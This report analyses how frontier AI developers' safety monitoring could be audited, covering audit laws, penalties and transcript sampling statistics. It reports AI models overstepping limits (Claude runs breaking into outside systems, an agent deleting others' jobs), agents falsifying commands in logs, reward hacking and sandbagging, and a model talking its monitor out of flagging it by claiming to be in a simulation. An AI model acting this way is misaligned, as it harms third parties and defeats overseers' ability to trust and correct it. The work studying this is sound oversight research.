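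Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, must now choose them. The oversight board reviews the working papers from some of each firm's audits. In 39 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2024, and 46 percent in 2023, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for the four largest firms was 20 percent in 2024.

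These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, and an audit with too little evidence may still have reached the right answer. Even so, AI auditing lacks the detailed standards and professional examinations that accountancy has had for decades, so the first AI audits are unlikely to be better than financial audits.

Inspecting auditors appears to improve their work. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors whose governments allowed American inspections with those whose governments blocked them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls. A law that creates AI auditors should therefore also assign someone to inspect their work.

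### The laws side by side

Under the American laws and the main federal bill, developers choose their own auditors, whereas European law lets the regulator do the checking itself.

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from January 1, 2028) | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary to judge compliance with the act | The developer in full; two state bodies and the public in redacted form |
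| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 9, 2026) | The client, from registered auditors only after 2028 | The client | Whatever the client agrees to show, since neither law makes a developer undergo an audit | The audited company |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | The developer | The developer | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary to judge compliance with its own framework | The developer and a Commerce Department official in full; the public in redacted form |
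| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (bill) | The developer, from a federal list of licence holders | Presumably the developer, under funding rules still to be written | Unredacted records, staff and systems needed to judge whether its safeguards are adequate | The same official and the developer at the same time; the public in redacted form |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, which can use its own staff or appoint experts | The European Commission | Documents, information and access to the model, including source code | The AI Office |

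Illinois was the first state to require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the safeguards: the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. These rules do not address the auditor's incentive to please a developer that might hire it again. Another weakness is that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive only a copy of the audit with "appropriate redactions".

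An Illinois audit is also narrow in scope, covering the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act, mainly by following its own published framework. If a developer commits in its framework to monitoring customers but doesn't mention test environments, it could pass the audit with the same coverage gap that Anthropic had.

California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring audits. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the governor signed SB 813, which had passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to certify organisations that can test frontier models (California State Senate, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Under an earlier version, a seven-member commission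 would have written the standards, and businesses that develop or deploy AI would have held two of its seats (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026).

Under AB 1405, the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that lawmakers loosened the independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit,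 and otherwise relies on a general ban on interests that would impair their independence. Unless that ban covers it, an auditor could ask a client for a job soon after giving it a favourable report.

The states' timetables are poorly aligned. Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028, when California's certification is first due, and California's register may take up to another year. Virginia is further behind. Transparency Coalition reports that the state's legislature has asked a commission to recommend a licensing law, which lawmakers may consider in early 2027.

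### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American design is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill has two levels of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards, explicitly including its "risk-monitoring", are adequate. The bill also covers models that the developer uses only internally. A verifier could therefore tell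 a developer that its framework should have covered test environments, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to do.

Several provisions encourage the verifier to be honest even though the developer hires it. The verifier must report at least every six months, and the report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer cannot privately soften it after submission. The report must describe any material limit on what the verifier could see. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which is the bill's closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

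The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. With this much protection, however, a careless verifier risks only its licence, and a regulator with few verifiers may hesitate to revoke a licence.

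### The EU AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without relying on the developer to hire them. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to impose these fines began on August 2, 2026.

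This resolves the conflict of interest in principle, but the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and its power to evaluate concerns the model more directly than the classifiers, alert queues and staff decisions around it. Outside evaluators that developers choose under the Code of Practice will still do much of the routine checking. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office to accredit those evaluators, and wants the Office and member states to support them with grants and other public funding. Developers would still choose their evaluators, but the evaluators would depend less on developers' fees.

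### Examiners inside the company

An examiner stationed at a company can see things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as a meeting in which someone decides to put off responding to an alert. On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors in major AI companies. The bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that state officials could halt a model's training in an emergency. The bill is at the start of the legislative process, and its value will depend on who hires the auditors, who pays them and who receives their reports.

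The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission selects and employs resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and they report to the commission. It recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. It normally rotates inspectors out after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff. The METR employees working inside Anthropic have comparable access, but they are there at Anthropic's invitation.

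Anthropic has called for mandatory outside evaluation. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that frontier models should be tested and audited as aircraft are. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer and leave them largely free to publish criticism of it. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, as in Illinois.

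### Warnings and objections

An audit can also do harm if people trust it too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior.

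Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers in the city and found only 18 that had posted an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Frontier developers would have less discretion, because computing power and revenue determine who is covered. But they write the frameworks that an Illinois auditor will measure them against.

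The Center for Democracy and Technology's second paper, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), acknowledges that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and spot problems that insiders miss, but says nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Business groups draw a different conclusion from much the same premise. In a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature", arguing that a register without objective standards would promote unreliable audits and create distrust.

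The Chamber is right that the standards are missing, but waiting would not necessarily produce them. Financial auditors developed their standards by doing audits, and SB 813 now tasks a state agency with certifying organisations. The lack of standards is a reason for auditors to make modest claims in the early years. An auditor could certify that it reviewed a given set of logs between given dates, without certifying that the company is safe.

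Finding qualified auditors is harder than paying for them, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford a few dozen. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to shrink the pool of candidates considerably at first, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Developers also hire from the same small group of specialists, at salaries that a non-profit cannot match.

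To protect secrets, both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let developers restrict copying and require confidentiality, though the federal bill requires restrictions on a licensed verifier to be "narrowly tailored".

### What silence is worth

Even with auditors, a regulator will still get most of its information from the developer. Whether the developer reports problems depends partly on what it could lose by not reporting them. Illinois can fine a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The same limits apply to a developer that skips its audit.

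In purely financial terms, staying silent is profitable whenever the expected fine, *p* × *F*, is less than the gain from silence, *G*, where *p* is the chance that the state finds out and *F* is the fine.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue, or about $192 million a week. Reporting an incident would delay a product and cost the developer 5 percent of one week's revenue, so *G* is $9.6 million. It could instead stay silent for 90 days past the deadline, with a 20 percent chance of discovery.

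| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 20 percent | Chance of discovery needed to outweigh $9.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | No chance is high enough |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 million for each day | $90 million | $18 million | About 11 percent |
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of turnover | $300 million | $60 million | About 3 percent |

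The Illinois fine would not deter this company even if discovery were certain. For the smallest developer in the law's "large" category, with revenue just above $500 million, the same delay would cost about $0.48 million, and a first fine would deter it if the chance of discovery were above 48 percent. A fixed cap therefore has the least effect on the largest companies. Courts also rarely impose the maximum, so the fines probably deter less than the table indicates.

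Besides being fined, a developer that gets caught may lose customers, victims may sue it under other laws, and officials who feel deceived may support harsher rules. These consequences could easily cost it more than $9.6 million, and they may explain why developers disclose as much as they do. But like fines, they depend on the developer being caught, and they fall partly on companies that report honestly.

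The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty also gives a developer that has missed the deadline a reason to come forward, because the fine grows by $1 million a day. Under a single capped fine, the developer would lose nothing more by waiting another month.

### Why looking harder can cost more

A developer that never searches its transcripts learns nothing that it has to report, and larger fines don't solve this problem. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that, for companies in general, if monitoring for employees' crimes raises the chance that the company itself will be punished, heavier punishment can lead it to monitor less.

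Suppose the same developer could search old transcripts for $1 million, with a 50 percent chance of finding an incident that would cost $9.6 million to report. Searching and reporting any incident would cost it $5.8 million on average ($1 million plus half of $9.6 million). Not searching would avoid these costs without exposing it to fines for failing to report. Raising those fines to $90 million would make it riskier to search and then hide an incident, but the developer could still avoid the fines by not searching.

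The reasonable-belief test in Illinois and New York can't apply to a developer that never turned the alerts on. Anthropic's July 2026 search of its evaluation transcripts was costly and embarrassing, and a company that cared only about its legal exposure might not have searched them.

Regulators can change this calculation by making the failure to look an offence in its own right, or by reducing what a developer loses if it finds something. The first option requires a law that specifies which activities a developer must monitor, and someone to check that it does. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could check this because risk monitoring falls within their remit. In Illinois, whether an auditor could check it would depend on how specific the developer's framework is, and a developer that expects an audit has a reason to keep its promises vague.

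### Protection for those who report themselves

Aviation shows how much people will report when reporting does not endanger their careers. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew descending towards Washington misread an approach chart and narrowly missed a hill. The crew told the airline, but no warning reached other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA jet made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

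The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. It removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA finds out about it some other way, provided that it was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and followed five years without another violation. NASA has received more than two million reports. This is good evidence that protecting pilots encourages them to report, but weaker evidence of how many crashes the scheme has prevented, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades.

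Frontier developers are companies with lawyers, so environmental law is a closer comparison than the rules for individual pilots. Since 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through systematic checks, disclose it within 21 days and correct it, usually within 60 days. Companies that meet every condition except systematic checking get a 75 percent reduction in the punitive part. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law, and it excludes repeat offenders and violations that caused serious harm.

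Two studies of this policy are relevant to AI. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Leniency is therefore probably not enough unless companies think the regulator might find the violation anyway. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Companies chose whether to take part, so some of the difference may be because those that did were already better managed.

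An AI version of the EPA's policy could waive penalties for a broken framework commitment when the developer found the problem in its own search, reported it promptly and preserved the transcripts. The waiver should not apply if a victim, a whistleblower or an auditor found the problem first, and victims should remain free to sue. Regulators would need to change one of the EPA's conditions, which denies credit for violations that a company discovers through monitoring the law already requires. If they kept that condition and made AI monitoring compulsory, developers would lose protection for problems found in the searches regulators want them to make.

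Aviation separates the office that receives reports from the one that punishes. California could easily do the same, since developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general brings cases. Developers would need a clear rule on what the Office of Emergency Services may share with the attorney general. If the rule were too restrictive, a reckless company could use its reports to protect itself from punishment.

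### Which failures appointment and penalties can reach

Changing who hires the auditor makes the most difference for dismissed alerts and withheld incidents, since these are the findings a client would most like its auditor to play down. An auditor who does not depend on the client to renew the contract can say openly that a decision was bad. Penalties also work best against withheld incidents, provided they increase with the company's size or with how long it withheld the incident. They can discourage altered records too, but a company willing to falsify its logs may think that doing so makes discovery less likely, which weakens the deterrent effect of any fine.

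These measures help with a coverage gap only if the law requires developers to monitor and lets the auditor judge whether the monitoring is broad enough. Otherwise an independent auditor can truthfully certify compliance with a framework that left the gap open. Missed detections are the least affected of the five. An auditor with no conflict of interest still has to find the dangerous transcript among millions that raised no alert, and no fine can make a developer report an incident that its classifiers scored as harmless.

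## Sampling transcripts and alerts

An auditor who cannot read every transcript can read a random sample and use it to estimate what the rest contain. This works well only for problems that occur often, and the incidents regulators most want to know about are very rare.

### The chance of catching a rare event

Suppose an auditor draws a fraction *f* of a developer's transcripts at random, and *K* transcripts in the whole pool are bad, meaning that each contains an incident the monitoring missed. Each bad transcript has a chance of 1 − f of staying out of the sample. The chance that all of them stay out is about (1 − f)^K, so the chance of drawing at least one is:

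1 − (1 − f)^K

(The formula is slightly off because an auditor never draws the same transcript twice, but in a large pool the error is negligible.)

In a July 2026 review of its hacking exercises, Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into outside systems. An auditor who read a random 1 percent of those runs would have had about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.99^6) of drawing any of the six. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to read about 39 percent of the runs, or roughly 55,400, since (1 − 0.393)^6 is about 0.05. The six runs with break-ins each lasted ten hours or more.

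Even then, the auditor would probably not have found all three incidents. Four of the six runs were part of one incident, an attack on a single company, and the other two incidents took one run each, so a 39 percent sample would include all three only about 13 percent of the time. The incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5's malicious software package, took a single run, so the auditor would have had a 39 percent chance of drawing it.

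Reviewers also miss some bad transcripts. If a reviewer recognises a bad transcript with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − fd)^K.

| Share of the 141,006 runs in the sample | Chance of catching at least one of the six, with a perfect reviewer | Chance with a reviewer who recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (about 1,400 runs) | 6 percent | 3 percent |
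| 10 percent (about 14,100 runs) | 47 percent | 26 percent |
| 39 percent (about 55,400 runs) | 95 percent | 73 percent |
| All of them | 100 percent | 98 percent |

The second reviewer would need to read about 110,800 runs to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one bad run. A reviewer who recognised fewer than 39 percent of bad runs could not reach 95 percent even by reading every run. The true chances are probably lower than the formula gives, because it assumes that a reviewer's mistakes are independent. A reviewer who accepts a model's justification in one of four near-identical runs will probably accept it in the other three.

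Before these incidents became known, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If that sample was small, it probably contained none of the six runs, in which case a better reviewing model would not have caught them.

### What a clean sample proves

An auditor who finds no bad transcripts in a random sample can still put an upper limit on the rate of bad transcripts in the full set. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95 percent standard, the highest plausible rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05. That rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

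If an auditor reads 10,000 random transcripts and finds no bad ones, the true rate of bad transcripts could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Anthropic later searched a pool of about 481 million transcripts, which would contain about 144,000 bad ones at that rate. It found four incidents, involving seven runs in all. A random sample of 10,000 from that pool would have had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including any of the seven. To be 95 percent confident that the pool held fewer than ten bad transcripts, an auditor would need a clean random sample of about 125 million.

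However, a clean sample of 10,000 conversations is good evidence against a common failure. If the classifiers had missed dangerous help in one conversation in 1,000, the sample would be expected to include about ten such conversations, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 20,000.

Anthropic used a small random sample when it reviewed the contractor traffic that had bypassed its bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which Anthropic's own teams had produced. Of the other 440, about 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 in full. They read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

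By the same arithmetic, if 30 sampled transcripts are all clean, about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning. This matters because, according to Anthropic, an attacker could probably have gained access by taking a red-teaming job at a vendor. The attacker would then have had a convincing excuse for asking about pathogens. Reading all 378 would have taken one person perhaps two weeks.

### Dismissed alerts

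Sampling is much better suited to checking dismissed alerts than to searching transcripts for rare incidents. There are far fewer alerts than transcripts, and mistakes by tired reviewers are presumably more common than cases of a model hacking into a company.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's reviewers dismissed 10,000 alerts last year. An auditor draws 200 of them at random, reads the transcript behind each one, and concludes that four, or 2 percent, were wrongly dismissed. The best estimate for the whole year is therefore 200 wrong dismissals, but because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 55 to 500. At 15 minutes per alert, the review takes 50 hours.

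The range is wide, but a regulator can act on it. Even at the low end, someone reviewed and dismissed dozens of real problems. A sample of 800 alerts with 16 wrong dismissals would narrow the range to about 115 to 325, but would take four times as much work to review.

The developer may well dispute the auditor's four cases. The result would be harder to dispute if two people judged each alert separately, without knowing what the company decided. The auditor should also include some alerts that the company upheld, or the judges will know that the company dismissed every alert they see.

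A count of errors does not show how serious they were. The alert that OpenAI staff dismissed on June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, would be one of the 10,000, and a sample of 200 would have a 2 percent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore read every dismissed alert in the highest severity class. It should also sample the lower classes, because the developer's own system assigned the severity and may have been wrong.

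Reading a small random sample is usually enough to find a common problem. During its freeze on changes in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in its production training mix as defective, after reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags. At that rate, a random sample of 30 tasks has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one defective task. A few hours of checking each month could have revealed the scale of the problem.

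### Reading more where the risk is higher

An auditor can also sample more heavily from groups of transcripts where problems are likely, then correct for this by weighting each bad transcript by one divided by its chance of selection. For example, if the auditor read one in five transcripts from a group, each bad one found there counts as five.

Suppose a pool of a million transcripts contains 10,000 from hacking tests and 990,000 from routine office work. The auditor reads 2,000 of the hacking transcripts and 1,000 of the office ones, and finds six bad transcripts, all from hacking tests. This gives an estimate of 30 bad transcripts among the hacking tests, and a simple random sample of 3,000 from the whole pool would probably have contained none of those 30. But the auditor has learned little about the office work, where the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of nearly 3,000 bad transcripts.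 If one of the office transcripts the auditor read had been bad, it would have counted as 990 and raised the total estimate to 1,020.

The weights depend on someone's opinion of where the risk lies. In February 2026, Anthropic did not regard its contractor platforms as a source of risk, so an auditor who took the weights from its analysis would have sampled nothing from those platforms. An auditor cannot estimate what happened in a group that had no chance of selection, so every group should get at least a small sample.

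The auditor also has to decide whether to sample individual chats or customers. A customer who plans to misuse a bacterium may spread questions about it over three evenings, leaving dozens of transcripts that each look harmless. The auditor is much more likely to recognise such a plan by choosing customers at random and reading everything each one wrote over a month than by sampling the same number of separate chats.

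### Anthropic's searches and the sampling frame

These calculations apply only to the sampling frame, the list of records from which the auditor draws. Anthropic's searches show that a frame can easily be incomplete, even when the company is trying hard to find its own mistakes.

The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on AI agents to do the search. Anthropic later explained that this is how it missed the set of transcripts containing the January break-in, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR.

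The wider search that followed covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts. It included all transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training tasks, and the logs of helper agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

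The delay in finding the January incident had more to do with the sampling frame than with the scale of the search, which The Next Web remarks almost no other developer could match. The January run was not in the July pool, so no random sample of that pool could have included it, however large.

Anthropic's definition of the July pool was also risky. The break-ins happened because Anthropic and its partner Irregular were wrong about which test environments had internet access. Anthropic then searched the runs where it believed access was possible, so the search relied on the same kind of belief that had just proved wrong. An auditor would do better to start from a list that does not depend on such beliefs, for example every run that used the company's computers, and then check it against records from elsewhere.

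The wider search was also limited, because about 472 million transcripts that showed no sign of internet access were not reviewed further. This made sense for finding similar break-ins, but an agent can do damage without leaving the company's network, as one did when it deleted other people's jobs on an Anthropic computing cluster. Reviewing a random sample of those transcripts would have helped detect other kinds of common failure, but not rare ones.

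A developer's sampling frame may also leave out what happens on other organisations' machines. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic did not count this among its four incidents, and the pool presumably excluded the institute's transcripts.

Even with a good list of records, whoever controls the selection can bias the sample. The auditor should finalize the list first and then pick from it using random numbers that the developer cannot predict. Otherwise, a developer could steer the auditor towards harmless records or alter the ones it expects the auditor to read.

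### Estimating what two searches both missed

Two independent searches of the same records can give an estimate of how many incidents neither of them found. Suppose the developer's search finds *n1* incidents, the auditor's finds *n2*, and *m* of them appear on both lists. The auditor found a share m/n1 of the developer's incidents. If the auditor found the same share of all *N* incidents, then n2 = N × m/n1, and therefore:

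N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones they catch the next time. The same formula can estimate the total number of incidents. If the developer finds 20 incidents, the auditor finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two searches found 25 different incidents, so together they missed about five.

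The formula works only if both searches cover the same pool and someone correctly recognises when two findings are the same incident. It also assumes that an incident found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. This assumption is hard to meet because some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 incidents, of which 30 leave obvious traces and 70 leave none. If each search finds 24 of the obvious ones, about 19 will be on both lists, and the formula will give a total of 30 because the searches agree closely, even though both missed the other 70.

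The formula doesn't give a reliable estimate for Anthropic's figures. The July search found three incidents and the wider search found the same three plus one more, so the formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, with none missing. But the searches covered different pools, AI did the searching both times, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider search.

An outside search would be more informative. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that METR received wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate the incidents. If METR assembled its own pool of transcripts and searched it without being told where the known incidents were, the overlap between its findings and those incidents could help estimate how many had been missed. But with only four known incidents, the estimate would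 be very rough.

The same reasoning had already worked at OpenAI, where the agents' message board and transcripts both recorded the same activity. METR's investigators first ran their check of 100 random messages on their second visit, and 15 of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI had given them. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six.

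Fifteen messages give only a rough estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. But even the top of that range meant that the investigators were probably missing most of the attack, and they told OpenAI so. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, put the share at roughly 30 percent, and invited them back. The original sample, which one person could read in an hour, had led OpenAI to let the investigators see a fuller set of data. In that set, the same check traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely agent.

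### Using the developer's own model as reviewer

AI does most of the reading in these searches. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it infeasible to manually check all its evaluation transcripts for cheating. It gives AI reviewers a scoring guide that lists the known ways to cheat on each test.

A guide like this helps only with known tricks. At OpenAI, METR's AI reviewers searched the transcripts for deception and at first missed the spoofed commands. The investigators came across examples in follow-up work, then wrote a search specifically for tampering that uncovered many more.

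AI reviewers also raise false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI reviewers caught about 98 percent of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a task. They caught 71 to 81 percent of artificial examples of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. But they raised three false alarms for every two real catches. The ratio gets much worse when real cases are rare. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless transcripts would produce about 9,200 false alarms in a pool of 9.2 million transcripts with only a handful of real incidents.

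A developer's own model may also accept the same arguments as the model under review. For example, the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation was, according to Anthropic, built on Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

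Removing the reasoning would not work in every case. The same monitor caught the break-in by Anthropic's internal research model, but probably only because that model had identified the harm in its reasoning. An auditor could run the reviewer twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and examine anything either run flags.

A reviewing model from another company would be less likely to share the blind spots of the developer's own model, but developers don't want to send their transcripts to a competitor. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem because the auditor can run it on an isolated computer in the developer's building. It may be less capable than the developer's best model, so using both seems better than using either alone.

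Someone has to measure even a good reviewer's detection rate. In a separate study, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 transcripts of AI research agents, and the model found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic was "cautiously optimistic" that this was most of them, since the agents' misbehaviour usually showed in their reasoning. The true number would be about 40 if Opus 4.8 caught 98 percent of the attempts, but about 52 if it caught 75 percent.

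The wider search found the four known incidents again, which is weak evidence on this point. A reviewer that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and Anthropic had already studied these incidents and knew how to look for them. Anthropic also warns that the absolute rates it gets from a single AI grader deserve more caution than comparisons between groups, and an estimate of how many incidents the monitoring missed is an absolute rate.

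The obvious check is for people to carefully read a random sample of transcripts, including ones the AI did not flag, although this can measure the detection rate well only for fairly common behaviour. Sampling also costs far less than reviewing every transcript thoroughly. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) cites the roughly $400,000 of computing credits that METR used at OpenAI. That is about $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts, and at the same price a review of 9.2 million would cost nearly $3 billion. Most transcripts are much shorter than those, but the choice between breadth and depth is similar at any price. A developer can scan everything superficially, and an auditor can then examine a few hundred transcripts closely to see what the scan missed.

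### Who may read users' conversations

Auditors can usually read transcripts of tests and internal work in full, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. But even these records may contain other people's data. In one of the break-ins, for example, Claude downloaded the email addresses of a real company's users.

Customers' conversations are more sensitive, and Anthropic has tried a way for outsiders to study them without reading them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group wrote a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user was working on. Claude answered them for a sample of about 250,000 conversations per group, and software clustered similar open-ended answers. The researchers received counts and short descriptions of the clusters, but not the conversations.

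Specialists at Imperial College London tested the privacy protection by spending two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

The same protections remove much of what an auditor needs to check a developer's monitoring. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, so the results would omit a lone customer planning an attack. Anthropic also withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, which is reasonable in public research but would hide missed detections from an auditor. The pilot's sampling frame was also incomplete because it left out business customers and developers who build on Claude through its programming interface.

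The descriptions also cannot show how common a harm is. The instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly, and it tends to overstate minor problems. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in nearly all of them. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how often something happens, and including an explicit "nothing notable" option in any question about problems.

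An auditor could combine this approach with a small amount of direct reading. A model would first sort a large sample of conversations into fixed categories, such as requests for help with a pathogen, and count how many the classifiers had flagged. The auditor would then read a few dozen conversations from each category, with names and addresses removed. Each account should keep the same code number so that the auditor can follow one customer over several days. Technical details should stay in, because the auditor cannot judge whether a question about a toxin deserved an alert without seeing the question.

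Dismissed alerts are again the best place to start. An auditor who checks 200 of them reads at most 200 people's conversations, all of which the developer's monitoring had already flagged. Checking for missed detections would require reading thousands of conversations, nearly all from people who had done nothing to attract attention.

### Which failures a sample can reveal

Sampling works best on dismissed alerts, where a few hundred cases are enough for a useful estimate of how often reviewers are wrong. It can also measure missed detections when they are common, say one conversation in 1,000, but it will almost never find a single catastrophic miss.

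Sampling can reveal a coverage gap only if the developer stored the relevant records and the sample is drawn from a set that includes them. A random sample of all of Anthropic's stored conversations in 2025 would probably have included some contractor traffic, and an auditor who asked for that traffic's classifier scores would have found that none existed.

To find incidents the developer has withheld, the auditor should check the developer's internal incident files, which are probably few enough to read in full. Sampling ordinary transcripts would be a very slow way to find an incident that managers already know about.

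Random sampling can reveal altered transcripts if the alterations are common and easy to recognise. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR's investigators saw at OpenAI contained falsified commands. A random sample of 40 of those transcripts would have had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one falsified command, though a reader would still have had to recognise it. A careful forgery looks like any other transcript, and a sample cannot include records that someone has deleted from the list it is drawn from.

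## Planted test cases

The worst incidents are too rare for a random sample to include them reliably, but a tester can create harmless imitations. In a planted test, an authorised tester introduces these imitations without warning the monitoring staff and counts how many the staff catch. The tester knows every planted case, so the detection rate is the number caught divided by the number planted.

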